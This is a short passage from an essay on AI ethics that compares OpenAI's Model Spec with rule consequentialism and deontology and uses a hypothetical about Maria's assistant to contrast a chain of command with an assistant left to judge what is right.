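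This somewhat resembles rule consequentialism, because the company aims to do good but its models follow rules and instructions. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also appeals to autonomy, which it may value for more than its results. The Model Spec also contains specific rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists several from an earlier version, including rules against lying, for protecting privacy, and about trying to prevent imminent harm. These rules are compatible with deontology as well as rule consequentialism.

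If Maria's assistant followed a chain of command, she could tell it never to break a promise to a friend without asking her. It would then check with her before accepting the food bank's request, unless a higher-ranking instruction applied, and nobody would need to settle her two friends' dispute. But if she told it only to do whatever was right on Saturday, it would need a view about whether her promise matters in itself.
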